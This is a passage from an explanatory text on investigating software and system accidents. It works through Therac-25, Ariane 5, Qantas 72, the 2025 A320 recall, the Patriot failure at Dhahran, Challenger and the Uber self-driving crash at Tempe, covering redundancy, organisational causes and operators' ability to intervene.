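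On 21 March 1986, an experienced operator at a clinic in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays when she needed "e" for electrons. She corrected it within about eight seconds, while the machine was still setting its magnets. Because of a programming error, the routine that set up the beam did not register changes made in that time, but another routine registered the correction and turned the turntable to the electron position. The patient therefore lay under an X-ray-strength beam with nothing to weaken it. His doctors had prescribed 180 rads. Later estimates put the dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads, delivered in less than a second to a spot about a centimetre across.

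The screen showed "Malfunction 54" and a dose well below the one prescribed. AECL's engineers examined the machine, could not reproduce the malfunction, and suggested an electric shock as the explanation. The clinic resumed treatment on 7 April. Four days later the same operator made the same correction, and the machine gave another patient a fatal overdose. Fritz Hager, the clinic's physicist, then worked with her at the keyboard until they could produce Malfunction 54 at will. The malfunction depended on how fast she typed, and AECL's engineers had typed too slowly to trigger it.

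AECL had already made a similar mistake. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, the company could not reproduce the fault and blamed a switch that sensed the turntable's position, though nobody had shown that the switch caused the accident. It redesigned the switch mechanism and claimed to have made the machine at least a hundred thousand times safer.

Blaming a software bug would have been more accurate than blaming a bad switch, but still inadequate, because the program contained more than one error. In January 1987 a patient in Yakima, Washington, received a fatal overdose caused by a different error, which correcting the Tyler error would not have prevented. The program checked the turntable whenever a certain variable was not zero. Each pass through a setup routine added one to the variable instead of setting it to a fixed nonzero value. Because the variable occupied a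 single byte, which can hold numbers only up to 255, it returned to zero on every 256th pass and the program skipped the check. The operator happened to press the "set" button on such a pass.

The older Therac-20 provides a nearly controlled comparison. Its software also contained the Tyler error, and users later found that certain ways of entering data blew its fuses. Because of its hardware interlocks, the error was only a nuisance and hurt nobody. The US Food and Drug Administration declared the Therac-25 defective in May 1986, and the repairs it eventually accepted included safeguards outside the program, such as a circuit to shut off the beam after a single pulse.

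### Ariane 5 flight 501

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 39 seconds after its main engine ignited. The inquiry board, chaired by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions, traced the loss to a number too big for the space the software had reserved for it.

Computers often store numbers in a fixed amount of space. *Software is Infrastructure* (Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can cause errors, using two almost identical programs that multiply the whole numbers from 1 to 30. One gives the correct answer, which has 33 digits. The other is written in a language whose ordinary whole numbers have less room, and it gives an incorrect 18-digit answer with no warning.

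The Ariane software's reaction to an oversized number destroyed the rocket. Two identical units, one active and one on standby, measured the rocket's position and movement. In each, a program converted a value related to horizontal speed into a format whose largest number was 32,767. About 37 seconds after ignition, the value exceeded that limit. The standby unit treated this as a fault and shut down, and the active unit did the same a fraction of a second later. The active unit then sent a diagnostic pattern, which the main flight computer processed as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles hard over to correct a deviation that had not occurred, and the rocket turned so far into the airflow that it broke up.

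The code came from Ariane 4, where it had worked. It aligned the measuring units before launch and had no purpose after lift-off, but engineers had let it run for about forty seconds into the flight so that a late halt in an Ariane 4 countdown would not require restarting the alignment. Ariane 5 did not need this feature, and it built up horizontal speed about five times faster than Ariane 4.

The engineers had considered this kind of overflow and found seven variables at risk, of which they protected four. They left the other three unprotected, partly to limit the load on the processor, because they judged that those values either could not physically get large enough to overflow or had a wide margin. This reasoning was sound for Ariane 4, but nobody repeated the analysis with Ariane 5's trajectory.

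Leveson counts the loss as a system accident, like the one at the English chemical reactor. The board blamed specification and design errors in the units' software. The rule that a unit should shut down after an error makes sense if the error comes from a damaged processor, because a healthy unit can then take over. The designers had planned for random hardware failures like this, but the error was in the program, so the rule shut down both units.

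The investigators had unusually complete evidence. Radio telemetry carried failure data only from the measuring unit that failed first, so they recovered the other unit from the debris and examined it. Simulations with the real software and trajectory then reproduced the failure. Similar simulations before the flight could have revealed the problem, but the engineers had replaced the measuring units with simulated output in the full system tests.

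### Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008 a Qantas Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when its autopilot disconnected. Two minutes later the aircraft pitched sharply nose-down and lost 650 feet. Less than three minutes after that, it did so again and lost 400 feet. More than a hundred of the 315 people on board were injured, twelve of them seriously. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) took three years to complete its report.

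The A330 carried three units that supplied flight data, including the angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that angle gets too large, the wing stalls. On the Qantas flight, one unit began to send false spikes, including an angle of about 50 degrees when the true angle was close to 2. The aircraft's altitude, read as an angle of attack, gives almost exactly that false figure, so the ATSB concluded that the unit had probably been attaching the wrong labels to its data.

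The flight-control computers had a filter for false readings. They normally used the average of the angles from units 1 and 2. If one of these strayed too far, the computers held the last good average for 1.2 seconds and then went back to the current readings. A single short spike, however large, therefore had no effect. But if a second spike was present when the 1.2 seconds ran out, the computers used it and commanded the nose down to prevent a stall that was not happening.

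SIDC's *Single Event Upset*, an article from a Belgian solar research centre, quotes the official finding that the accident required both the fault in the data unit and the "design limitation" in the flight-control software. The ATSB knew of only three cases of the data fault in 128 million hours of operation, and one pitch-down of this kind in 28 million flight hours. A reasonable amount of ordinary testing would probably not have found the problem, but a designer who asked what the filter would do with two spikes 1.2 seconds apart could have found it on paper.

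The ATSB had too little evidence to decide whether a particle from space had set off the data unit by causing a bit flip, which changes a 0 to a 1 or the reverse inside a chip. It found the other triggers it examined unlikely. Clive Dyer, a radiation specialist at the University of Surrey who advised the investigation, also told Space.com for its article *Struck by a cosmic ray* that the question had been left open. Two other accounts differ from the ATSB's conclusion. Code7700's *Bit Flips*, on a site for pilots, calls the flight the classic aviation example of a bit flip, while SIDC reports that the ATSB thought a bit flip extremely unlikely. Airbus was able to redesign the filter without knowing what the trigger was.

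### The Airbus A320 recall of 2025

A particle strike is also the leading explanation for a more recent case, which is still under investigation. On 30 October 2025 a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched down at 35,000 feet in clear, smooth air. It lost only about 100 feet, but 18 passengers and four flight attendants suffered minor injuries, and the crew diverted to Tampa. These figures come from the preliminary account of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which the independent website NTSB Reports (2025) reproduces.

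Suspicion fell on one of the aircraft's two elevator aileron computers (ELACs), which move the control surfaces that pitch and roll it. BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a short notice from the French accident bureau, reports that the aircraft pitched down for four or five seconds, probably as control switched from one ELAC to the other. The autopilot stayed on and corrected the movement.

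Four weeks later Airbus (2025) announced that "intense solar radiation may corrupt data critical to the functioning of flight controls". Its alert to airlines, *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025), narrowed the problem to one model of the computer, the ELAC B, running software version L104. Earlier versions on the same hardware were unaffected. In the worst case, the aircraft's elevators could move without a command and overload its structure. Airlines had to return both computers to the previous version, L103+, before the next flight, which Airbus estimated would take three hours of work. According to SIDC, the problem affected around 6,000 aircraft, roughly half of the Airbus aircraft in service, and fewer than 100 were still on the ground by 1 December.

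Space weather researchers doubt that solar activity caused the fault on 30 October. SIDC points out that no burst of solar particles was in progress, and Dyer calls the radiation levels unremarkable. Both think a cosmic ray, a particle from outside the solar system, is a more likely cause. The repair is the same either way, but the source of the particle affects how often the fault could occur. Cosmic rays reach aircraft all the time, so if a single one could cause the fault, every flight with L104 was exposed. Solar storms would then have added to the risk. One arrived on 11 November, before the recall, and SIDC reports that radiation at cruising height rose to nearly ten times its usual level.

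In *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, Daniels (2026), an engineer who has worked on aircraft software for decades, suggests how new software could make a computer more vulnerable to radiation. He explains that airliners do not normally use radiation-hardened chips, which are bulkier and slower. They rely on other computers to outvote the one that a particle has hit, and on precautions in the software. For the landing gear of the Airbus A380, for example, his team kept three copies of every critical value, one of them with all its 0s and 1s reversed. If a particle corrupted one copy, the program could detect the mismatch and restore the value from the others. Daniels suspects that L104 added a function that lacked this sort of protection and that the other computers did not cross-check, but he says this is a guess because Airbus has not published the details.

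The official findings are still provisional. The NTSB's account mentions "a concern with ELAC software design as a possible contributing factor". The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which replaced the agency's original emergency order in July 2026, also describes a malfunction of the computer as a possible contributing factor. Both rest on a preliminary assessment by Airbus. According to SIDC, Airbus tested possible causes in a simulator connected to real aircraft components and ruled out everything except a particle strike. Because Airbus reached this conclusion by elimination, it depends on the list of possible causes being complete.

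The NTSB's investigation covers more than the ELACs. The agency sent other components from the aircraft to their manufacturers for testing, and the German firm Northrop Grumman LITEF later joined the inquiry as a technical adviser.

Passengers suing JetBlue and Airbus favour another explanation. AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent* quotes their claim that JetBlue knew of a recurring fault when control switched between ELACs. Their lawyers point out that the French notice mentions a switchover but not radiation. However, the notice summarises early information from the United States and gives no cause. A switchover and a particle strike could also both have happened, since a computer disturbed by a particle might well have handed control to the other one.

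### What a second copy protects against

Engineers duplicate parts because physical breakdowns are mostly local. A particle that hits one computer does not affect the one beside it, and two bearings seldom seize at the same time. When three computers vote, the two healthy ones outvote the damaged one. This is a large part of why bit flips rarely cause problems on airliners.

A second copy of a faulty program produces the same error when given the same inputs. On Ariane 5, both inertial reference units shut down because of the same software error, and a third running the same program would have shut down too.

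The Qantas aircraft had two good data units and one bad one, which is the situation that triplication is meant for. Had the computers simply taken the middle one of the three angles, a single wild reading could never have got through. They used an average of two and a timer, and all three primary flight-control computers had the same algorithm. The spare hardware worked, but the software did not make full use of it. (The Boeing 737 MAX had less protection than this, because its automatic trim system acted on one angle-of-attack sensor at a time.)

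Voting can also fail if the parts share their surroundings. Hardy describes a 2009 accident at a coal plant in New South Wales, where a chute dropped waste rock into trucks. The chute could open only if a truck blocked two of three lines of sensors and someone gave a command by remote control. On the day of the accident, the truck blocked one line and dirt on the lenses blocked another, which satisfied the vote. The command came, whether by accident or on purpose, and ten tons of rock fell on the cab and killed the driver.

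Having separate teams write separate programs reduces shared design errors but does not eliminate them. John Knight and Leveson tested this approach in 1986 with 27 programs that students at two universities wrote independently from one specification. They ran every program on a million test cases. In 1,255 of these cases at least two programs failed together, far more often than chance would explain, because different people tend to make mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem. Defenders of the approach objected that students are not professional engineers and that separate programs still fail together less often than identical copies do. The second point is correct and makes separate programs worth having in some systems, but it does not justify treating their failures as independent. Separate programs also cannot correct errors in a specification that all the teams were given.

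The Therac-20's interlocks were a better backup for this purpose because they physically prevented one dangerous combination, whatever its cause, rather than repeating the computer's calculation. An analyst who finds a duplicated part should therefore list what the copies share, such as code, specification, inputs and power supply, and ask what would prevent the hazard if any of these were faulty.

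### Faults that will not repeat

After the JetBlue flight, mechanics replaced the suspect ELAC, found no further faults in tests and cleared the system for service, according to the maintenance entry in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset causes injuries*. A bit flip usually does no lasting damage, so a computer that has suffered one may pass every test afterwards. Replacing the computer is a reasonable way to deal with a broken part, but if the replacement runs the same software, the aircraft is as vulnerable as before.

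A failed attempt to reproduce a fault shows only that it did not occur under the conditions of the test. At Tyler, early tests did not reproduce the fault because the person at the keyboard typed too slowly. Investigators should write down what they held constant, such as timing, temperature, the order of inputs or the person at the keyboard, and then vary it. They should also ask the people who were present at the accident to repeat exactly what they did.

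If the fault still does not return, old records may help. The ATSB found that the data unit from Qantas 72 had sent similar false data on a flight in 2006, which made a one-off external cause less plausible. Hardy also describes a Titan IV rocket that broke up about 40 seconds after launch in August 1998. Exposed wires had shorted and briefly cut the power to its guidance computer. When the power came back, a navigation unit falsely showed that the rocket had pitched up, and the computer steered it down so hard that it broke apart. The investigators never found out what had damaged the wires, but they found hundreds of wiring defects in the factory's records, as well as earlier short circuits in flight. They also found that the guidance system could not tolerate a brief interruption in power, which engineers could correct without knowing which wire had failed.

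## Tracing causes back to the organisation

Once an analyst knows what the hardware and software did, they must find the decisions that led to it. An organisational cause needs as much proof as a mechanical one. The analyst should name the decision, its date and the person or office that made it, and produce a document that records it. "Management neglected safety" is not enough, because it doesn't identify a decision that anyone could check. The analyst then has to show the steps that led from the decision to the dangerous state of the machine, and ask whether the hazard would have existed without that decision.

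### The Patriot failure at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. A Patriot air defence battery guarding the nearby air base did not fire at the Scud. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traced the failure to a timing error in the software and dated most of the decisions behind it, so this is a good case for practising the method.

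When the Patriot's radar detected something that might be a Scud, the computer predicted where the object should appear next, using its speed and the time of the last detection. The radar then processed only signals from a small region around that point, called the range gate. If the gate was in the wrong place, the computer found nothing there and could not track the missile.

The system's clock counted tenths of a second as a whole number, and the software multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. But 0.1 has no exact form in binary, just as one third has no exact form in decimals, and the computer had room for only 24 bits. The value it stored was too small by about 0.000000095, so it lost about 95 billionths of a second with every tick. The battery had been running for more than 100 hours:

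100 hours × 3,600 seconds × 10 ticks = 3,600,000 ticks

3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 seconds ≈ 0.343 seconds

GAO calculated that a timing error of a third of a second shifted the range gate by 687 metres. That implies a missile travelling at about 2,000 metres per second, but the Scud speed given elsewhere in the same document, 3,750 miles per hour, produces a shift of about 575 metres. Either shift would put the gate far off target. Army officials said the system would lose a Scud once the gate had shifted by 50 per cent, which corresponds to about 137 metres and 20 hours of running.

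This usual explanation is incomplete. Skeel pointed out in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* that tracking depends on the interval between two radar pulses, not on the absolute time. If both times are short by the same third of a second, the error almost disappears when the computer subtracts one from the other.

According to Skeel, the errors stopped cancelling when programmers adapted the old software to handle fast ballistic missiles. They added a routine that converted the time more accurately, but did not put it in all of the half a dozen or so places in the program that needed it. The computer therefore subtracted a less accurate time from a more accurate one, and the resulting interval contained the whole accumulated error. Skeel does not say who told him this, and GAO does not mention the routine.

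If he is right, the rounding was a latent condition that did no harm for about twenty years, until the incomplete change made it dangerous. An analyst who stopped at the rounding would trace the accident to a decision made in the 1970s and miss the more important one, made after the Army sent Patriots to the Gulf.

The Patriot's designers expected it to defend Europe against aircraft and cruise missiles, moving often and running for only a few hours at each site. In the Gulf, batteries stayed in one place. American commanders had portable data recorders but did not use them because they feared that a recorder might shut the system down. Israeli commanders did use them, and on 11 February the Patriot Project Office in Huntsville, Alabama, which maintained the software, received Israeli data showing that the range gate had shifted by 20 per cent after eight hours.

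The shift grows in proportion to running time, so a shift of 20 per cent after eight hours becomes 50 per cent after twenty. Army officials did not work this out. They thought the Israeli case was unusual and assumed that other crews did not run their systems for eight hours at a stretch. They still corrected the software and released the new version on 16 February. On 21 February the office warned users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate, but did not say how long was too long. The battery at Dhahran must have last been started around that date or earlier. The corrected software arrived there on 26 February, the day after the attack.

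| Decision | Who made it, and when | What would probably have happened otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Store a tenth of a second in 24 bits | The original designers, 1970s | There would have been much less error to accumulate |
| Use the better time conversion in only some places | Programmers adapting the software, between August 1990 and February 1991 | The errors would have gone on cancelling, if Skeel is right |
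| Leave the data recorders unused | US commanders, during the deployment | The Army might have noticed the shift sooner, though nobody can say how much sooner |
| Warn about long run times without giving a number | Patriot Project Office, 21 February | Crews could have restarted the system in time |
| Take ten days to deliver the correction | The Army, 16 to 26 February | A delivery a day or two faster could have removed the hazard |

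The warning of 21 February is the clearest organisational cause. Restarting the system took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero. An instruction to restart every eight hours would have kept the shift at or below 20 per cent without the need to write or ship new software. This assumes that the crew would have received and followed the instruction.

It is much harder to say whether the soldiers would have lived. *Technical debate over Patriot performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999) compared the Army's two studies of the Patriot with an analysis of news footage by two MIT scientists, and found an "absolute contradiction" over how well it had worked. Accurate tracking would have removed the hazard of a missile that the defence could not follow, but the Patriot might still have missed.

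### Challenger

At Dhahran, two weeks passed between the Israeli data and the attack. The decisions that led to the loss of the space shuttle Challenger built up over nearly ten years, and most seemed reasonable at the time.

Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between segments of its booster rockets to keep hot gas in. The day before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, warned that the seals might fail in the cold and advised against launching below 53°F (12°C). Thiokol's managers overruled them. The temperature at lift-off was 36°F (2°C), according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*.

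Most people concluded that managers had knowingly broken the rules to keep to a schedule. NASA had persuaded Congress to fund the shuttle by promising that it would largely pay for itself, partly by carrying commercial satellites, so the agency needed frequent flights. The sociologist Diane Vaughan chose the case because it looked like typical misconduct.

Vaughan changed her mind about the Challenger disaster after studying the records, and published her findings in 1996 in *The Challenger Launch Decision*. Her later summary, *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, attributes the disaster to "mistake, not misconduct". NASA's own documents showed that actions the presidential commission had called violations followed the agency's rules.

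Vaughan called her finding the normalisation of deviance, the gradual acceptance of a known departure from safe practice because no disaster has followed it. NASA's engineers had originally predicted no such damage to the boosters. When it appeared, the engineers and managers responsible for the boosters treated it as an increased risk. They then looked for a local cause, fixed it, and used tests and calculations to satisfy themselves that the boosters could tolerate that much damage. That conclusion became their standard for the next case, so they accepted increasing amounts of damage.

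The pattern of damage made the problem harder to notice. Most flights came back undamaged, and when damage did occur, it seemed to have a different cause each time. The shuttle was also a new design that NASA intended to reuse, so everyone expected to repair something after each flight.

Thirty-four people in Utah, Alabama and Florida held the final discussion by telephone. Thiokol's engineers wanted a decision before midnight, when expensive launch preparations were due to begin. In their hurry, they divided up the charts and faxed them without checking them together. NASA's managers found errors that undercut the engineers' argument and criticised it unusually harshly.

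Thiokol's staff then left the line to confer, and their managers reversed the recommendation. When they rejoined the call, nobody at the other two sites knew that the engineers still objected, and the engineers did not know that people at those sites had expected a cancellation. All but one of the engineers thought the boosters would suffer more damage but survive. The one who feared worse said nothing during the call.

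After the disaster, two of the commission's investigators compared temperature with booster damage across all the launches and found a clear link. The engineers had the data for this comparison but had not made it.

### Mistake or calculation

Vaughan contrasts her account with the "amoral calculator", a manager who weighs the cost of obeying a rule against the cost of breaking it. The best-known example is the Ford Pinto. In internal documents, Ford compared the cost of redesigning the car with a monetary value for the lives that would be lost under the existing design, and it kept producing the car after people had died.

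Such cases may be less common than they seem. Vaughan cites Peter Grabosky's review of 17 cases of misconduct in public bodies, only two of which showed signs that anyone had carefully weighed costs against benefits. But the sample is small, and people who make such calculations have good reason not to write them down.

The difference between deliberate wrongdoing and normalisation affects both the remedy and the evidence an investigator should look for. Fines and prosecutions may deter a calculating manager, but they have little effect on one who believes that the launch is safe and within the rules. Deliberate wrongdoing tends to leave altered reports, concealed test results and broken rules, whereas normalisation leaves a series of properly approved documents in which managers accept slightly more risk each time.

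Vaughan thinks schedule pressure influenced both engineers and managers by shaping what seemed reasonable before anyone consciously weighed anything. That is plausible, but an outsider would struggle to tell whether a manager was influenced this way or privately chose to put the schedule first.

In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after a piece of insulating foam hit its wing during launch. The investigation board found that the agency had come to accept foam strikes much as it had accepted damage to the O-rings. This finding supports Vaughan's theory, but *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* notes that she largely wrote the relevant chapter of the board's report, so it is weaker support than an independent finding would be.

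### Four recurring mechanisms

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) identifies four mechanisms that recur in such cases. They make a useful checklist, provided the analyst still proves each causal link.

*Production pressure* makes safety work feel like an obstacle. The usual sign is a shift in the burden of proof. NASA's engineers normally had to show that a shuttle was safe to fly, but on the eve of the Challenger launch they had to show that it was unsafe. An analyst can look for this shift by comparing the evidence managers demanded before approving work with the evidence they demanded before stopping it.

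People get *false assurance from past success* when they treat the absence of a disaster as proof of safety. A run of safe flights does provide weak evidence of safety, so Barkett and colleagues go slightly too far in calling this inference logically invalid. But a spacecraft with a 1 in 50 chance of being lost on each flight still has about a 67 per cent chance of completing twenty flights safely (0.98²⁰).

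Information can be lost between departments without anyone hiding it, which Vaughan calls structural secrecy. The shuttle had 60 million parts, so senior reviewers relied on briefings from the people who worked on each one. At Dhahran, crews did not know how long they could safely run their systems, and the office in Alabama did not know how long the crews were running them. An analyst can find such gaps by listing who knew each important fact, and when, and comparing that with who needed it.

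*Weakened outside oversight* often begins when a regulator and a company grow used to working together and the regulator stops checking for itself. Barkett and colleagues give the example of the Boeing 737 MAX, for which Boeing employees did much of the safety certification on the regulator's behalf. NASA's reviewers, by contrast, attacked the engineers' analyses aggressively, but they could challenge only what the engineers showed them. Investigators should therefore check whether an overseer ever found a problem using its own data.

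These mechanisms are common. Barkett and colleagues cite a review of 33 studies that found the same dynamics in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. But the review was about how researchers had applied the idea of normalisation, so this finding is unsurprising, and we cannot tell from it how often organisations with all four mechanisms avoid an accident.

### When developers hear from users too late

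Military software is especially vulnerable to lost information because its developers usually work for a different organisation from its users. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, argues that this is an important and neglected cause of military accidents. Normal accident theory and research on high-reliability organisations mostly focus on what happens after a system enters service, but Ding thinks many of the decisions that matter are made years earlier, when officials and contractors settle what the software should do.

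The US military has typically bought software by the "waterfall" method. Officials settle the requirements first, and contractors then design, build, test and deliver the system. The troops who will use it have little say until the tests, when changing the basic design is slow and expensive. Ding expects this to cause accidents in three ways: the screens and controls confuse people, developers do not discover how crews will use the system, and faults that testers find go uncorrected.

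Ding tests the theory on three accidents and one success. In July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The crew believed the aircraft was descending towards them, although the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded that it was climbing. The display did not show whether an aircraft's altitude was rising or falling, so operators had to work this out by comparing readings. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA, told Ding that he had argued in the 1970s for an indicator that would show this. Jaffe acknowledged that his managers had some sound objections, such as limited display space and the risk of overloading the crew with information.

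The Patriot is a stronger example. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen, and locked on to another American aircraft, whose pilot destroyed the battery's radar. Training exercises had already shown that the system was poor at telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones. Tests had also shown that it could mistake an aircraft for a missile, but nobody had corrected this or included it in the crews' training.

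In the third accident, the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with a tanker near Singapore in 2017, and ten sailors died. Confusing touch-screen controls contributed to the collision. The Navy had modernised the system without consulting its own specialists in how people use equipment. In a Navy survey afterwards, crews overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls.

Ding's example of success is the software that scheduled flights during the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. An Air Force team had developed it in short cycles with constant feedback from users. When the number of flights overloaded the program, the team fixed it within twelve hours. This shows that a team in close contact with its users can repair software quickly. It is weaker evidence about accidents, because the operation lasted only 17 days and a scheduling program is very different from a weapon.

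A more serious weakness is the choice of cases. If most military software comes from the waterfall method, most accidents will involve waterfall software even if the method makes no difference. Ding would need to compare accident rates for similar systems developed in different ways. GAO's *Software Challenges in Mission-Critical DOD Systems* offers some independent support, since it found recurring problems with requirements and testing across the US military. However, it describes consequences such as delays, extra costs and poor performance rather than accidents.

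Ding also uses Dhahran as an illustration, but overstates his case. A warning that specified a number of hours might well have prevented the failure, although he argues that better organisation within the Army could not have. He also writes that the Army did not prioritise the corrected software, whereas Army officials told GAO that arranging wartime transport caused the delay. The officials had an obvious reason to prefer that explanation, but Ding offers no evidence against it. It is also unclear whether earlier feedback would have helped. Crews in the 1970s expected to move every few hours, so they might only have confirmed what the designers already believed.

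### Culture, hindsight and where to stop

Sceptics object that "culture" can explain any accident after the fact, since an investigator can call a company's culture bureaucratic if it followed its rules and lax if it broke them. Barkett and colleagues, who apply the four mechanisms to AI laboratories, admit a similar difficulty, because a company that revises its safety policy may be drifting towards danger or learning from experience. They suggest checking whether each revision responded to new safety information, which would point to learning, or to competitors, which would point to drift.

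Investigators can test rival explanations by writing down what each one predicts and then looking for evidence that only one of them predicts. Ding, for example, looks for faults that people knew about, that did not make the system more complex, and that better training could not have fixed, because neither of the older theories predicts that such faults would cause an accident. Vaughan's account of Challenger does fairly well on this test, because deliberate misconduct should have involved broken rules and concealment, and she found neither. The test cannot settle whether pressure influenced people without their noticing, since that would leave no record.

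Hindsight can also make hazards look more obvious than they were at the time. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) write in *Unsafe at any AUC* that the hazards behind disasters such as Chernobyl, Bhopal and Challenger were "well-known beforehand but not acted upon". But a hazard can be well known to one team and unknown to the people making the decision, or it can be one of hundreds on a list. Vaughan found that signs of booster damage that look alarming today seemed weak, mixed or routine to the engineers at the time.

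An analyst can reduce hindsight bias by reading only documents written before the accident, in order of date, and by counting similar warnings that were not followed by an accident. The Vincennes case has an unusually good source of this kind. Auditors had been examining tests of the Aegis system since September 1987 and finished their interviews four months before the ship fired on the airliner, so hindsight had little influence on their list of weaknesses in the tests. They also examined five other weapons systems. If the tests of those systems were just as poor, poor testing alone does not explain why Aegis was involved in a disaster.

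The evidence from Dhahran was available before the accident. The Israeli data arrived two weeks before the attack, and anyone could have used it to calculate the twenty-hour limit that day. The number of competing warnings is harder to establish. The Army changed the Patriot's software six times during the conflict, but GAO does not say how many other problems the office was dealing with that month. This number is often missing because many organisations, like NORAD before June 1980, keep no record of warnings that turn out to be harmless.

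The analyst must also decide how far back to go, since every decision has earlier causes. Thiokol's managers felt pressure from the launch schedule. The schedule was tight because NASA had promised Congress a shuttle that would largely pay for itself, and it had made that promise because money for space was short. The Vietnam War was partly responsible for that shortage, but few people would find it useful to list the war as a cause of the accident.

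Investigators can also stop too soon. According to Ding, the 153-page official report on the Vincennes refers to the ship's captain more than 70 times but never mentions RCA. He attributes this partly to the fact that such boards typically consist of military operators reluctant to implicate senior procurement officials.

Kroll and colleagues describe a sensible scope that includes as much of a system's development, operation and management as the analyst needs to trace the paths to a defined loss. The analyst can go back one decision at a time for as long as there is evidence for the link, a different choice would probably have removed the hazard, and somebody could choose differently in future. It is then worth looking one step further to see whether the recommendations would change.

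Tracing the causes of the Dhahran failure leads back to the assumption that a Patriot battery would run for only a few hours at a time. Going back further, to Cold War planning for the defence of Europe, adds nothing that the Army could use. For Challenger, the analyst should go back as far as NASA's promise to Congress, because NASA and Congress could agree on a slower schedule, but not as far as the war.

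No rule fully settles where to stop tracing causes, because different people can change different things. A battery commander can order a restart, the Patriot Project Office can send a clearer warning, and Congress can change how the Army buys software. Investigators working for each of them could reasonably stop at different causes, so they should state whom the analysis is for and why they stopped there.

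## Judging whether the operators could have intervened

Restarting the Patriot system at Dhahran would have cleared its timing error, but the crew could not have prevented the failure because they did not know that a restart was needed. An investigator therefore has to check what the crew knew as well as whether a restart was possible.

To avoid this mistake, the analyst can break the ability to intervene into five conditions and look for evidence of each one:

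1. *A signal.* The operators could see, hear or feel that something was wrong. The evidence is what their displays showed at the time, which may differ from what the recorders stored.
2. *Understanding.* They knew the system well enough to work out what the signal meant and what their controls would do.
3. *Authority.* Their rules and superiors allowed them to act.
4. *A working control.* They had a switch, pedal or command that would actually stop the unsafe behaviour.
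5. *Time.* They could do all this before the loss occurred.

The operators need all five. The time condition is an inequality:

detection + diagnosis + decision + action < time remaining before the loss

The time available to intervene starts when a signal first becomes available. The time needed to act includes the machine's response time, since a car keeps moving after its driver hits the brakes. Estimates of how long operators take should come from ordinary operators who do not know what is coming. A manufacturer's assumption about reaction times, such as Boeing's for 737 MAX pilots, needs evidence.

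### The last six seconds at Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives a detailed timeline.

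The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 44 mph. The software classified her as a vehicle, then an unknown object, then a vehicle again, and later a bicycle. Whenever the classification changed, the software ignored her earlier positions, so it could not work out that she was walking across the road. It could recognise pedestrians, but its designers had not provided for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The system reported no sensor faults, and the software failed while running as its designers had specified.

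The software predicted a collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking hard, because false alarms would otherwise have made the car brake violently. The company relied on the operator to handle real emergencies, but the car gave her no alert when the delay began. By the time the delay ended, the car could not avoid Herzberg within the braking limits Uber had set, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a collision less severe. With 0.2 seconds left, the car sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown.

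The operator had been looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. She looked up about a second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

Investigators who visited the site at night found it much better lit than the video from the car suggests. The video shows Herzberg for only the last two seconds or so, which makes the crash look almost unavoidable. In a police test, an officer driving the same car could see a stand-in pedestrian 637 feet before the point of impact. Anyone watching the road could therefore have seen Herzberg well before the crash.

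The time condition depends partly on the car's speed and how hard it could brake. Police found that it could brake at about 0.92 g on that road, or 29.6 feet per second squared. It was travelling at 44 mph, or 64.5 feet per second.

Stopping distance: 64.5² ÷ (2 × 29.6) ≈ 70 feet

Time to cover 70 feet at 44 mph: 70 ÷ 64.5 ≈ 1.1 seconds

Full braking therefore had to begin at least 1.1 seconds before impact. Subtracting 1.1 seconds from the time remaining gives the time the operator had to notice Herzberg, understand the danger, decide to brake and press the pedal.

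| Starting point | Seconds before impact | Seconds left to start braking |
|---|---|---|
| Radar first detects Herzberg | 5.6 | 4.5 |
| Car leaves a bend and she comes into a driver's normal field of view | 3.9 | 2.8 |
| Volvo's own collision warning would have sounded, according to a simulation | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| Uber's software predicts a collision | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| Operator looks up | about 1 | none |
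| Uber's alert sounds | 0.2 | none |

The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver had 1.9 seconds to start braking after the bend. It seems to have subtracted the full 2.1 seconds that the car needs to stop, which understates the time the driver had, because a car takes longer to reach the point of impact when it is braking. American road designers commonly allow 2.5 seconds for a driver to see a hazard and start braking, so most attentive drivers could probably have stopped in time.

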